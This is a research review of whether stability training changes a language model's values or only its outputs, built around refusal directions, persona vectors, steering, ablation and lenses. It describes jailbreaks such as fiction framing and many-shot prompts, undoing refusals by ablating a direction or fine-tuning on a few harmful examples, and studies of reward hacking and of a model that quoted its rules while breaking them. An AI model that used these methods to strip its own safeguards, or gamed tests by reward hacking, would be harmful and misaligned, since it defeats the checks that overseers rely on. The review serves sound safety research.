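# Does stability training change a language model's values or only its behavior? Evidence from internal representations

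## What stability training is and what it might change

Stability training is any training meant to make a language model keep its values, its persona or its refusals when users push against them, try to manipulate the model, or take it into settings its developers did not foresee. Developers apply it after pretraining, the first phase, in which a model learns to predict text. Stability training may change the model's disposition, or it may only teach the model what to output on prompts that resemble the training prompts. The two can look alike from outside, so researchers try to tell them apart by examining the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers while it processes text.

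In a typical failure, a model refuses a direct request for help building a bomb but complies when the user then asks for realistic fiction about building one. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compares this failure, called a jailbreak, with a milder one called sycophancy. In the milder case, a user mentions an opinion on a factual question, and the model wrongly agrees, although it answers correctly when no opinion is given. In both cases, the model responds correctly when asked directly, but an irrelevant cue changes its response.

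Even a mild cue can produce sycophancy. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, compared five ways of pressing a wrong answer on a model. Simply stating the wrong answer drew more sycophancy than appealing to authority or to what other people think. So a model that has learned to resist appeals to authority may still accept a plain assertion, and a test that uses only appeals to authority would miss this.

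### How developers train for stability

In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with the responses they want and adjust the model's weights to make each next token (a word or piece of a word) of those responses more probable. Preference optimization raises the probability of a whole preferred response relative to a rejected one, either by training directly on such pairs or by using a second model that scores responses. For stability, the preferred response maintains a position and the rejected one gives it up. Lambert (2026) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that preference training, unlike supervised fine-tuning, also shows the model which responses to avoid.

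Consistency training takes its targets from the model itself. Irpan and colleagues let a model answer a clean prompt, then train it to give the same answer when the prompt is wrapped in a leading opinion or a jailbreak. A variant trains the model's activations on the wrapped prompt to match those on the clean one. The training extends behavior the model already shows and, as Irpan and colleagues say, teaches no new good behavior.

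Character training aims to give a model a stable personality across all conversations. Lambert quotes Amanda Askell of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describing the procedure. Researchers write down traits, and the model generates questions to which those traits are relevant, answers them, and ranks its answers by how well they fit the traits. There is little public research on the method, and Lambert writes that as of 2026 nobody outside the companies knows its core trade-offs.

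All of these methods give the model a training signal on particular prompts. What carries over to other prompts depends on how the network absorbs that signal, which developers do not choose directly. Few studies train a model for value stability and then examine its internal representations, so most of the evidence comes from related work on refusals, consistency, character, and models that researchers have deliberately made worse.

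### What counts as a value

A model can describe and endorse a value without acting on it, so a usable definition has to refer to action. A value is a standard that determines what the model does when standards conflict. If honesty and politeness would lead to the same reply, that reply doesn't show which one the model follows.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tests this ambiguity with models that dispatch trading ships in a fictional world. One model first trained on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximize profit. Both then trained on the same 8,192 worked examples, in which following the charter and maximizing profit mean choosing the same ship. This shared training left the models with different values. On new cases where the charter and profit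 favor different ships, the charter model followed the charter 90% of the time and the profit model chose profit 92% of the time.

The authors then replaced 164 of the examples, 2%, with cases that favored the opposite motive. Charter-following in the charter model fell from 90% to 13%, and profit-taking in the profit model fell from 92% to 46%. In ordinary chat, though, the charter models trained with and without these cases both knew the charter and endorsed it at roughly equal rates, so interviewing them would not have revealed the difference. In a related run with reinforcement learning, the model sometimes quoted charter phrases word for word in its reasoning, then picked the profitable ship anyway.

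The setup also measures how strong a value is by how much extra cost the model will accept to follow it. The charter's choice cost on average about 1.5 times as much as the cheapest one. As that premium rose, the charter model trained only on ambiguous examples kept to the charter, while the one trained with 2% conflicting examples abandoned it more and more. The percentages come from a fictional trade and a much shortened version of ordinary post-training (the training that follows pretraining), so they shouldn't be expected to hold for a commercial assistant. The design of the test carries over better, because finding out whether stability training gave a model a value requires cases in which following that value means giving something up.

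### Why a behavioral score does not identify its cause

Passing such tests does not establish what produced a model's behavior, as Jose and Stastny (2026) show in *Shallow Beliefs*. They trained an open model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, on about 56,000 synthetic documents that present reward hacking as a harmless way for developers to find flaws in their tests. Reward hacking means getting a high score on a task without doing it, for instance by ending a program before the checks on it can run. After training, the model expressed this belief when asked directly and applied it to related tasks. It also held on to the belief more than the untrained model did under hostile instructions, self-critique and debate over several turns. This is close to how one would test a model for stability.

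In a different kind of test, the researchers trained the model to reward hack and looked at what else changed. Learning to hack tends to make a model worse in unrelated ways, which is called emergent misalignment, unless a prompt during training tells the model that hacking is acceptable. If the documents had instilled that same belief deeply, they should have protected the model as the prompt does, but they did not. Across runs, the document-trained models scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined measure of misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had never seen the documents. The researchers suspect that the documents strengthened the link between hacking and bad character that they were supposed to break.

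When the documents instead linked hacking to a particular style of moral reasoning, a link the model did not have before, the effects of later training did match the documents. Jose and Stastny conclude that such training can add an association much more easily than it can override one. They tested one model in one environment, with a fairly small number of documents, and a belief about hacking differs from a disposition to stand firm. Still, the result is a concern for anyone who relies on pressure tests, because the model withstood pressure even though the underlying association had not moved in the intended direction.

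In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) find that, across language model evaluation, benchmark and safety scores can improve while the property they are supposed to represent remains uncertain. A 95% refusal rate, for example, is consistent with several different explanations of what happens inside the model.

### Three accounts of what training changes

On the **surface account**, training adds a response rule for familiar inputs and leaves the model's underlying dispositions unchanged. This would explain the bomb story, because fiction does not trigger the rule. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) gathers the evidence for this view from refusal training. Fine-tuning on as few as ten adversarial examples can undo an aligned model's refusals. Safety training mostly alters the probabilities of a response's first few tokens, and it depends on a small fraction of the neurons.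 A single direction in the model's activations can mediate refusal.

These findings show that refusal is fragile, but not that training changed nothing else. One direction may carry the final decision to refuse while much computation about harm feeds into it, and training could have altered that computation too. Ulurmak and Kurban treat the shallow reading as a hypothesis tied to the particular models and interventions tested so far, which seems right.

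Behavioral transfer is evidence against the narrowest version, in which the model learns only a rule tied to the wording of the training prompts. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) describes reward-based training against sycophancy that used explicit appeals to authority as the pressure. Across five base architectures, the trained models also yielded less to forms of pressure absent from training, such as doubts raised in a follow-up or a doctor's opinion mentioned in passing. The authors infer that the training affected a general mechanism of social agreement. Such a narrow rule could not produce this transfer, though a broader learned rule might.

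The **reweighting account** holds that training makes some existing persona representations more active and others less, without building new ones. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, Anthropic, February 2026) gives the fullest version. In this account, a model has to simulate the people who write human text and the characters they write about in order to predict that text, so it learns many characters during pretraining, including real people, fictional ones and earlier chatbots. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, and users of an AI product mostly interact with that character.

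More formally, pretraining gives the model a distribution over possible Assistants, and each training example acts as evidence about which of them is the real one. Written as Bayes' rule, for training prompts $x_i$ and responses $y_i$, the idea is

$$P(\text{persona} \mid \text{training}) \;\propto\; P(\text{persona}) \prod_i P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{persona}).$$

Training makes characters who would have given the trained response more likely and the others less likely. In stability training, each example in which the assistant keeps a correct answer against a pushy user favors every character who would do the same, including the calm expert and presumably the stubborn pedant. Because a distribution over characters remains after training, the conversation still provides evidence about which character the Assistant is. Marks and colleagues explain one kind of jailbreak this way, arguing that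 a prompt with very many examples of compliance overwhelms the model's earlier estimate of who the Assistant is. A request for fiction could work similarly, by making a less scrupulous character more likely.

Evidence from inside models mostly suggests that post-training reuses representations learned in pretraining. Sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as a few active features out of many, usually still work on a post-trained model when trained on its pretrained version. The Assistant Axis, the direction that separates the default assistant from other characters, already exists before post-training. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites work that tracked persona directions, including sycophancy, through the pretraining of two open model families and found that early directions still steer the finished models. The same paper cites a result that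 is harder to explain by reuse: post-trained models give up their own correct answers under a bare challenge, which base models rarely do. Post-training may have selected an overly agreeable character, or it may have taught something new.

Marks and colleagues acknowledge that current methods may find representations that survive from pretraining more easily than those that post-training creates. In that case, the search would find reuse whether or not post-training had also created new representations. They also leave open how much of an assistant's behavior its persona explains, and one of their own observations bears on that question. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user flips a coin to choose between a task the model prefers and one it disprefers, then had the model continue the user's words. It wrote the outcome that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other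 outcome 1% of the time. The pretrained version did not show this pattern, so post-training had affected how the model writes the user's text as well as the Assistant's.

Under the **restructuring account**, training changes the representations themselves, or how later computation uses them. *MENTIS* (2026) compared the internal geometry of four model architectures before and after preference training. The largest changes appeared on safe prompts, whereas they should have appeared on unsafe ones if training had only added a refusal filter. The paper does not claim that the changes on safe prompts cause the aligned behavior. Skill learning is loosely similar, since Marks and colleagues mention small models that seem to acquire chess ability from scratch during fine-tuning. They expect that much more post-training would leave more room for this kind of change.

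These accounts can all be true of one model. It could have a surface rule about explosives, a reweighted persona behind its tone, and some rebuilt mechanisms for resisting arguments. Researchers need a few tools to measure which account holds for a given behavior.

### The tools

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, passes text through a stack of layers. For each token, it keeps a vector, which is a list of numbers (thousands of them in large models). Each layer reads this vector, computes an update from it and adds the update back. This vector is called the residual stream.

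To find a direction for some behavior, researchers run the model on two sets of examples, record the residual stream at a chosen layer $\ell$, and subtract one average from the other. Lambert gives the **difference-in-means** formula as

$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{|S^+|}\sum_{i \in S^+} a_\ell^{(i)} \;-\; \frac{1}{|S^-|}\sum_{j \in S^-} a_\ell^{(j)},$$

where $S^+$ holds the examples that show the behavior, $S^-$ those that show its opposite, and $a_\ell^{(i)}$ is the activation for example $i$, averaged over the tokens of the response. If $S^+$ holds responses full of flattery and $S^-$ responses free of it, the result is a persona vector for sycophancy. With requests the model refuses and requests it answers (and activations taken from the prompt), it is a refusal direction.

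A toy case with two numbers per vector shows the arithmetic. Say the average activation is (5, 5) on refused requests and (2, 1) on answered ones. The refusal direction is then $v = (3, 4)$, which has length 5. The **projection** of an activation $h$ measures how far it lies along that direction:

$$p = \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}.$$

For a new request with $h = (4, 2)$, the projection is $(12 + 8)/5 = 4$. Under the reweighting account, we would expect stability training to raise the projection on pushy prompts and leave the direction unchanged.

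**Cosine similarity** compares two directions and ignores their lengths:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}.$$

Cosine similarity runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (perpendicular) to −1 (opposite). If training moved the refusal direction from (3, 4) to (4, 3), the similarity between the two would be 24/25, or 0.96, which is only a slight turn. Lambert reports a similarity of −0.843 between the vectors for an outgoing and a solitary personality, which makes them nearly opposite. A large turn would suggest restructuring, but a small one would not rule it out, because later layers may have begun to treat the same direction differently.

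**Steering** adds a multiple of the direction while the model runs, $h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$, and the researcher watches whether behavior follows. **Ablation** takes the direction out:

$$h \leftarrow h - p\,\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}.$$

In the toy case the activation (4, 2) becomes (1.6, −1.2), whose projection on $v$ is zero. If the model then stops refusing, its refusals depended on that direction.

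All of these require the researcher to name the behavior in advance. A **sparse autoencoder** does not. It learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation from a few of them:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d f + b_d.$$

Here $f$ lists how active each feature is, and the ReLU function sets negative values to zero. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalizes activity, so most entries of $f$ end up at zero. A researcher then inspects the texts that activate a feature and names it. The names are interpretations, and the reconstruction always loses some information.

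### Reading a concept and showing that the model uses it

A projection or a trained classifier (a probe) can read a concept from a model's activations. This decoding evidence shows that the information is present, but not that the model's later computation relies on it. A probe can use anything that correlates with the label in its training data, including the phrasing of the prompts.

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes a probe for sycophancy that kept working on held-out questions, close paraphrases and an unseen dataset. At its original threshold, the probe dropped to chance under different forms of influence, such as a user challenging the model's answer after it was given. The paper attributes the failure to the threshold, so the activations may still carry a usable signal. But a monitor with a fixed threshold would have done no better than chance on the framings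 that stability training is supposed to cover.

Changing a model's activations and observing its output provides causal evidence. Irpan and colleagues used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They ran Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, on a question with and without a misleading suggestion, then copied the activations from the clean run into the run with the suggestion. The model avoided sycophancy 49% of the time without patching, 65% with patching at layer 20 alone, and 86% with patching at every layer and prompt token. So the suggestion acts through the prompt's activations at more than one layer. The experiment does not identify a concept inside those activations because it replaces them entirely.

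Steering gives more specific evidence. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) reports that adding the vector for sycophancy makes a model flatter the user, and presents this as a causal relation between the vector and the trait. This shows that the direction can produce the behavior, but in normal use the model may produce it in another way. Strong steering can also damage unrelated abilities, as Anthropic found when it steered against unwanted traits after fine-tuning. Ablation, which removes the direction, tests whether the behavior depends on it.

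A direction that passes both tests in the trained model may have worked the same way before training. To show that stability training changed the model's disposition, a researcher has to show that training moved the model along the direction, then move the trained model back and see whether it gives way again. If it doesn't, the training worked at least partly through something else.

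## Choosing the models, prompts and controls to compare

To show that stability training moved a model along a direction, a researcher needs the model from both before and after the training. These two models are rarely enough, because activations and behavior also shift for reasons unrelated to stability.

### Which models to compare

Without the earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's weights), a researcher who finds a refusal mechanism in the trained model may attribute it to the training when it formed during pretraining. *SafeEvo* (2026) reports working refusal circuits, sets of components that together produce refusals, in base models that had no safety training. Supervised safety training then gradually changed the existing refusal circuit in Llama-3-8B. The similarity between the original circuit and those several steps later was about 0.60, where 1 means identical.

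The starting model can also affect how training turns out. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), activations recorded before narrow harmful fine-tuning predicted how well aligned the model's answers to individual test questions would be afterwards. Some apparent effects of training may therefore come from the starting model.

A third model should go through matched training on harmless data. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained two small open models on general question-and-answer data with no safety content. In every case, the models complied with more of the 440 unsafe requests in a benchmark after training. They then had one of the models, Llama-3.2-1B, answer the same questions and trained it on its own answers. Harmfulness rose far less, so most of the original increase came from the new content rather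 than from the fine-tuning process itself.

For stability training, the harmless control should get the same number of examples, of similar length, with the same learning rate and number of updates, but the examples should be ordinary conversations instead of ones that put pressure on the model. The difference between the stability-trained model and this control estimates the effect of the stability content. The earlier checkpoint is still needed to tell whether stability training raised a trait or ordinary training lowered it.

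Both kinds of training need several runs with different random seeds, the numbers that determine things like the order of the training data. Fraser and colleagues found that one recipe, applied to one model with one dataset, could give a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which reran a single recipe in the same way but measured language ability, the variance between runs was about twice the sampling variance that error bars usually show. Researchers therefore need to know how much two controls differ from each other before they can interpret a gap between one stability-trained model and one control.

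A model's behavior can also depend on its pretraining seed, and most researchers cannot average over this variation because they have only one pretrained model. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small transformers on statements about the geometry of 5,175 cities, changing only the seed. They then taught each model to compute angles between cities within the same region and tested it on angles that crossed regions. The pretraining losses were within 5% of each other, but cross-region accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. These are toy models, so the spread may not be as large in full-scale language models, but it would still be risky to generalize about a stability method from results on one base model.

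### Which prompts to use

The same experiment shows why the test prompts must go beyond the training distribution. After fine-tuning, the median model scored 0.89 on new but familiar, within-region angle questions, and models that never generalized did as well on these as those that did. In stability training, the familiar kind is whatever form of pressure the developers used. If they used appeals to authority, the test should include bare assertions, repeated challenges, emotional appeals and slow escalation over many turns. These test prompts are best set aside before training starts, because developers who see a failure will be tempted to train on it.

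The test set also needs prompts without pressure, to show whether the training changed ordinary conversation. It needs prompts in which the user is right, because a model that had learned never to change its answer would otherwise pass every pressure test. Some trained behaviors appear only when the prompt contains a particular cue, and an ordinary held-out set will usually miss them.

Researchers comparing activations should run all the models on identical text. If each model writes its own reply, a difference between their activations may only reflect different wording. A baseline for chance is also useful. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* compares the overlap between activation shifts on training and test prompts with the overlap that random vectors produce, and a monitor for drift needs a similar baseline.

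### What each account predicts

The three accounts predict different results in these comparisons. The table gives the change each one predicts in a stability-trained model, relative to the harmless control.

| Measurement | Surface account | Reweighting account | Restructuring account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal directions | Same direction; projection rises only on prompts like those in training | Same direction; projection rises on many kinds of harmful or pushy prompts | Direction turns, or steering and ablating it have new effects |
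| Persona vectors | Old vectors still work; projections move only on familiar prompts | Old vectors still work; projections move on most prompts, and steering back restores the old behavior | New vectors differ from the old ones, or the old ones steer the model poorly |
| Persona features (sparse-autoencoder features that track a kind of character) | Same features, with changed activity only on familiar prompts | Same features, some more active and others less | Some features have no earlier counterpart, or the old autoencoder reconstructs activations badly |
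| Unfamiliar inputs | Old behavior returns | New behavior holds until a prompt calls up a different character | New behavior holds as far as the rebuilt mechanism reaches, whichever character is active |
| Later harmful fine-tuning | A small dose brings the old behavior back | Relapse is fairly quick, because the old personas are still available | Relapse takes longer, because training has to undo the new mechanism |

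No single row is enough to answer the question. A model might remain stable on unfamiliar inputs under either the reweighting or the restructuring account, and steering results would then be needed to tell the two apart. The bottom row provides the weakest evidence, because the speed of relapse depends on several things besides how deeply training changed the model.

### Later fine-tuning as a test

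A simple test is to fine-tune the trained model on a small amount of harmful data and record how quickly the old behavior returns. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports a well-controlled version on models that had become safe through probe-guided fine-tuning. Each attack used 400 conversations, and the percentage that was harmful varied between arms. Every model received identical data, and scores from before the attack served as the baseline. Safety was lost even in the arm with no harmful conversations, so the harmful content alone cannot explain the result. The paper suggests, without testing it, that further training overrode a small weight update.

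A fast relapse is not necessarily evidence for the surface account. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) argues that models resist being moved away from their pretraining distribution and return to it quickly under opposite fine-tuning, an effect it calls rebound. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) summarizes that work as finding that models trained on more aligned data start out safer but then deteriorate faster. If so, a fast relapse could follow from more thorough training.

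In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) found that safety-trained models reverted rapidly, however long the safety training had lasted. Models trained to be misaligned also recovered within a few steps of benign training, so quick reversal isn't limited to good behavior.

They derive a formula for the pull back toward the earlier state. Let $\pi^+$ be the probability that the model's answer will be aligned and $\pi^-$ the probability that it won't. Let $\tilde\pi^+_i$ and $\tilde\pi^-_j$ be the probabilities of particular next tokens within the aligned and the non-aligned answers. In the simplest case, where training on one token does not affect the others, the pull is

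$$-\pi^+\sum_i(\tilde\pi_i^+)^2 \;+\; \pi^-\sum_j(\tilde\pi_j^-)^2 .$$

A negative value pulls the model away from alignment. Suppose 90% of the probability goes to aligned answers. If they all start with the same token, the sum of squares is 1 and the first term is −0.9 × 1 = −0.9. If they start with four equally likely tokens, the sum of squares is 0.25 and the term is −0.9 × 0.25 = −0.225. So safety training on narrow data should be easier to reverse than training on varied data.

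Huang and colleagues tested this with four safety datasets, ranging from one fixed refusal template to answers in many styles. Starting from the same safety rate, models trained on the less varied datasets lost safety faster, even when the later training used ordinary instructions. The forces are too complex to measure in a large model, so the experiments test only the formula's qualitative predictions. Still, the results imply that a relapse test may partly measure how varied the stability data was, so a comparison of two methods should use equally varied data for both.

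Models with the same score can also differ in ways that show up only under further training. In a third stage, Huang and colleagues gave the original safety data again to models whose safety scores had returned to about the pretrained level. Models that had originally been safety-trained for longer recovered faster. A few steps of malicious training could likewise revive misalignment in a model that had apparently been cured of it.

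### Matching behavior before looking inside

If two models behave differently, a difference in their activations may simply reflect that difference in behavior. Researchers can avoid this problem by matching the models' behavior before comparing their internal states. Models can behave similarly while differing internally, as an experiment by Yang and Park illustrates. They trained a weak model to imitate a strong one's next-token predictions, and agreement on the most likely token rose from 0.81 to about 0.84, but the weak model's score for learning the cross-region task stayed at the floor, 0.07. Copying the strong model's activations at one layer instead raised the scores of two weak models to 0.28 and 0.27.

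In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) apply a behavior-matched comparison to safety training. They used open Qwen1.5 models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters and ran each condition three times. In one condition, they trained the raw model on 1,000 prompts with safe responses. In the other, they first trained it on the same prompts with harmful responses, then gave it the same safety training. Afterwards, both kinds of model refused nearly all of 320 requests from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful behaviors, with average compliance rates between 0% and 0.4%.

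**The Jacobian lens.** To look behind the refusals, the researchers translated activations into words. Only a model's final layer converts directly into words, through a fixed matrix $W_U$ that gives every token in the vocabulary a score. An older method, the logit lens, applies that matrix to earlier layers as if they all used the same coordinates, and it often fails there. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) to correct for this. For each layer $\ell$, it estimates how a small change in an activation would change the final-layer activations at the same token and later ones. The average over positions and about a thousand ordinary prompts gives one matrix per layer:

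$$J_\ell = \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{prompts},\; t' \ge t}\; \frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}.$$

Here $L$ is the final layer, $t$ is the position of the activation and $t'$ is the position of the token it affects. The lens multiplies an activation by $J_\ell$, then normalizes the result and applies $W_U$, as the model does after its last layer. The top-ranked words are those the activation tends to make the model say, now or later, across many contexts. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the lens showed "halfway" and "done" in the middle layers, although neither word was in the prompt or the reply.

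The lens finds only concepts that fit in a single token, and it is noisy in roughly the first third of the layers. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) explain in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* that the noise arises because the lens replaces all the remaining layers with one linear map, and the error grows with the distance to the output. This map is an average, which is the best possible linear map only if activations follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution.

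**Blinded judging.** Yang and colleagues took the lens's top 20 candidate words at four points in each answer, for 800 prompts spread evenly across eight hazard categories. Another language model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, saw only the prompt, the hazard category and the word, and rated how concretely the word related to harm. In a second pass, it assigned the word a role. The main measure counts words that name a harmful goal or a practical means, such as "phishing", and excludes words that recognize a danger or express caution.

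Human annotators audited 700 prompt-word pairs. They confirmed 107 of 110 explicit hazard terms. On the 100 pairs that two people rated, the two ratings agreed 94% of the time under a rule that tolerated some differences. The audit checked relevance but not roles, and the main measure depends on both.

Models with earlier harmful training had more hazardous words in their internal representations when they refused, at all three model sizes. The average gap was largest at 4B, at 0.106 words per list of 20, or about one extra word in every ten lists. The gap was near zero at the first layer and widened in deeper layers, reaching 0.255 near the middle of the 4B model. The lens works badly in early layers, which may partly explain the small gap there.

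The gap was positive at every model size for self-harm, exploitation, privacy abuse, economic wrongdoing and deception. Results for the other categories were mixed. At 7B, the gap was −0.066 for cyber abuse and −0.093 for identity-targeted abuse, so the directly trained models had more hazardous words available in those two categories.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the lens. In one run of the 4B model, it was 0.052 with the logit lens, 0.121 with a Jacobian lens fitted to each checkpoint, and 0.302 with one lens fitted to the raw model and used for both. At 0.5B, the logit lens found essentially no gap. A shared lens reads both models the same way. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) also uses a single lens, fitted on the original model, to check whether trained models internally treat a stated fact as false. But a lens fitted before training may misread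 the model after training, so it makes sense to report results from both a shared lens and lenses fitted to each checkpoint.

**The susceptibility gap.** Yang and colleagues then gave both kinds of model the same harmful fine-tuning. Let $R(M)$ be the attack success rate of model $M$, and let $T_B^{(q)}$ stand for training on $q$ harmful examples. The increase for one model is

$$G(M,q) = R\big(T_B^{(q)}(M)\big) - R(M),$$

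and the baseline-adjusted susceptibility gap is

$$H(q) = G(M_{B\to G},q) - G(M_G,q),$$

where $M_{B\to G}$ had harmful training before its safety training and $M_G$ had only the safety training. With invented numbers, suppose the directly trained model complies with 2% of requests before the update and 20% after it, while the previously exposed model goes from 4% to 34%. The increases are 18 and 30 points, so $H$ is 12 points. Comparing only the final rates would give 14, two of which were there before the update.

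The table shows measured values, with the internal gap averaged over the eight kinds of hazard. The three right-hand columns give the susceptibility gap in percentage points.

| Qwen1.5 size | Internal gap (words per list of 20) | After 200 harmful examples | After 600 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.07 | 6.7 | 6.9 | 2.7 |
| 4B | 0.11 | 12.1 | 7.4 | 0.5 |
| 7B | 0.07 | 4.1 | 3.4 | 5.7 |

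Earlier exposure mostly made the models relapse faster. At 4B, the gap closed with more harmful training as the directly trained model caught up. At 7B, the gaps are smaller than or close to the variation between runs (a standard deviation of more than 7 points in both groups after 200 examples). The 4B model has both the largest internal gap and the largest early susceptibility gap, but three model sizes are too few to establish a relationship between the two. The paper describes a regression that would test this relationship hazard by hazard but reports no estimate from it.

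The design has no path on which the model first trained on harmless answers, so the effect of harmful content cannot be separated from that of extra training. The extra training was considerable, at about 250 updates in the first phase (harmful examples in batches of 4) compared with about 16 in the safety phase (safe examples in batches of 64). The later harmful update reused the 1,000 prompt pairs from the first exposure, so the model may have relapsed faster partly because it was relearning particular examples. The near-zero attack rates come from a single benchmark, and the two kinds of model might have differed on other requests. The lens was applied to each model's own answers, so different wording could account for part of the gap.

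Even with those problems fixed, hazardous concepts behind a refusal would not amount to harmful values. A model has to understand a request for a phishing email to refuse it well, just as a fraud investigator has to know how fraud works. The researchers separated words related to recognizing a danger from words related to the means of causing harm, but representing those means is still different from being inclined to use them. They also did not test whether removing the hazardous concepts slowed the relapse, which would be needed as evidence that the concepts help cause it.

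With some changes, the design would suit stability training well. One model could go straight into stability training, a second could first be trained to flatter users, and a third could first have the same amount of neutral training. If all three then resisted pressure equally well, comparing their projections on the sycophancy vector and their responses to later training on flattering examples would show whether stability training had removed the second model's flattery or only hidden it.

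It is hard to predict how the result would change in a current commercial assistant. Qwen1.5 dates from 2024, and its safety training here was one pass over 1,000 examples. Longer training might erase more of a model's history or only hide it better. The internal gap is largest in the middle of the three model sizes, so there is no clear trend with size to extrapolate from.

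## Comparing refusal directions before and after training

Researchers have studied the internal representations of refusal more closely than those of any other stable behavior. Refusals are easy to recognize, and researchers can vary the request that triggers one while keeping everything else fixed. Nearly all of this evidence comes from training models to refuse harmful requests, so it applies to training for steady values or personas only by analogy.

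In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues reported that refusal in the chat models of the time depended largely on one direction in the models' activations. When they removed it, the models tended to answer harmful requests, and when they added it, the models refused harmless ones. This finding gave the surface account much of its appeal, because a safeguard that depends on one direction looks like something added at the end of training. However, the finding does not show when the direction formed or what it represented before safety training.

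In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) describe refusal as a cone that contains several independent directions, with the difference-in-means direction as its axis. If that is right, two checkpoints could share the whole cone and still have somewhat different difference-in-means directions.

### Measuring a direction layer by layer

A model has a separate refusal direction at each layer. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, estimate them as differences in means over 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. Activations usually grow as they pass through the network, so the raw difference $r_\ell$ tends to grow as well. They therefore divide it by $\mu_\ell$, the average length of the activations at that layer:

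$$\tilde r_\ell = \frac{r_\ell}{\mu_\ell}.$$

Suppose the difference has length 2 at an early layer where activations average 20, and length 6 at a late layer where they average 120. The normalized values are 0.10 and 0.05, so the early layer separates the two kinds of request more strongly relative to its scale. Plotting the normalized value across layers gives a rough idea of where the model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

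Researchers compare checkpoints by taking the cosine similarity of their refusal directions at the same layer. They need to judge the result against both chance and noise in the estimates. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the size used by Llama-3.1-8B, two random directions typically have a cosine within about 0.016 of zero, so a value of 0.2 is low but much higher than chance would explain. To measure the noise, Nguyen and colleagues re-estimated their directions from resampled prompts. The cosines mostly stayed above 0.9, but they fell to between 0.7 and 0.8 in the early and middle layers of the trained Qwen3-8B models. In those layers, a similarity of 0.75 between two checkpoints might reflect only the choice of prompts.

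### Why a low cosine does not prove changed function

A small example shows the problem. Let the horizontal axis represent how harmful a request is and the vertical axis how ready the model is to refuse. In the base model, harmful and harmless requests differ only in harmfulness, so the measured direction is $r_B = (5, 0)$. After training they differ in both respects, and the direction is $r_T = (3, 4)$. The cosine is

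$$\cos(r_B, r_T) = \frac{5\cdot 3 + 0\cdot 4}{5 \cdot 5} = 0.6,$$

an angle of about 53 degrees.

Whether the angle between $r_B$ and $r_T$ matters for refusal depends on the later layers. Suppose those layers compute a refusal score $s = w \cdot h$ from the activation $h$, and the model refuses when the score exceeds 3. With $w = (2, 1)$, adding either direction raises the score by 10. With $w = (0, 1)$, adding $r_B$ leaves the score unchanged, while adding $r_T$ raises it by 4, even though the cosine between the directions is still 0.6.

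Adding and removing a direction can also lead to different conclusions. Take $w = (2, 1)$ again and a harmful request with activation (3, 4), which scores 10. Removing $r_B$ leaves (0, 4), which scores 4, so the model still refuses. Removing $r_T$ leaves (0, 0), and the model stops refusing. In this example, adding the base direction can trigger a refusal, but the trained model's refusals do not depend on it.

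Comparing checkpoints requires a transfer test. The researcher takes a direction from one checkpoint, adds it to or removes it from a second checkpoint, and compares the effect with that of the second checkpoint's own direction. The test works just as well for persona vectors.

### Truthfulness carries over, refusal mostly does not

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, ran such tests on two directions. For truthfulness, they took simple statements, such as one placing a city in a country, and subtracted the model's mean activation on false statements from its mean on true ones. The directions were very similar in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, a version with supervised fine-tuning, and the finished chat model. A classifier built from the base model's direction also worked on the chat model's activations. Its accuracy was within about 4 percentage points of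 that of a classifier built on the chat model itself on all six datasets tested, and higher on three of them.

They then used the direction to change the models' answers. Let $P$ be the average probability of answering "true" minus that of answering "false" on a set of false statements, and $\tilde P$ the same quantity after steering. The intervention effect is the share of the possible change that steering achieves:

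$$\mathrm{IE} = \frac{\tilde P - P}{1 - P}.$$

If steering moves $P$ from −0.6 to 0.76, the effect is 1.36/1.6, or 0.85. In the Llama models, the effects of the base direction and the trained model's own direction never differed by more than 0.04. This fits the reweighting account about as well as any result on post-training, though nobody expected training on refusals and instructions to change how a model represents whether a city is in France.

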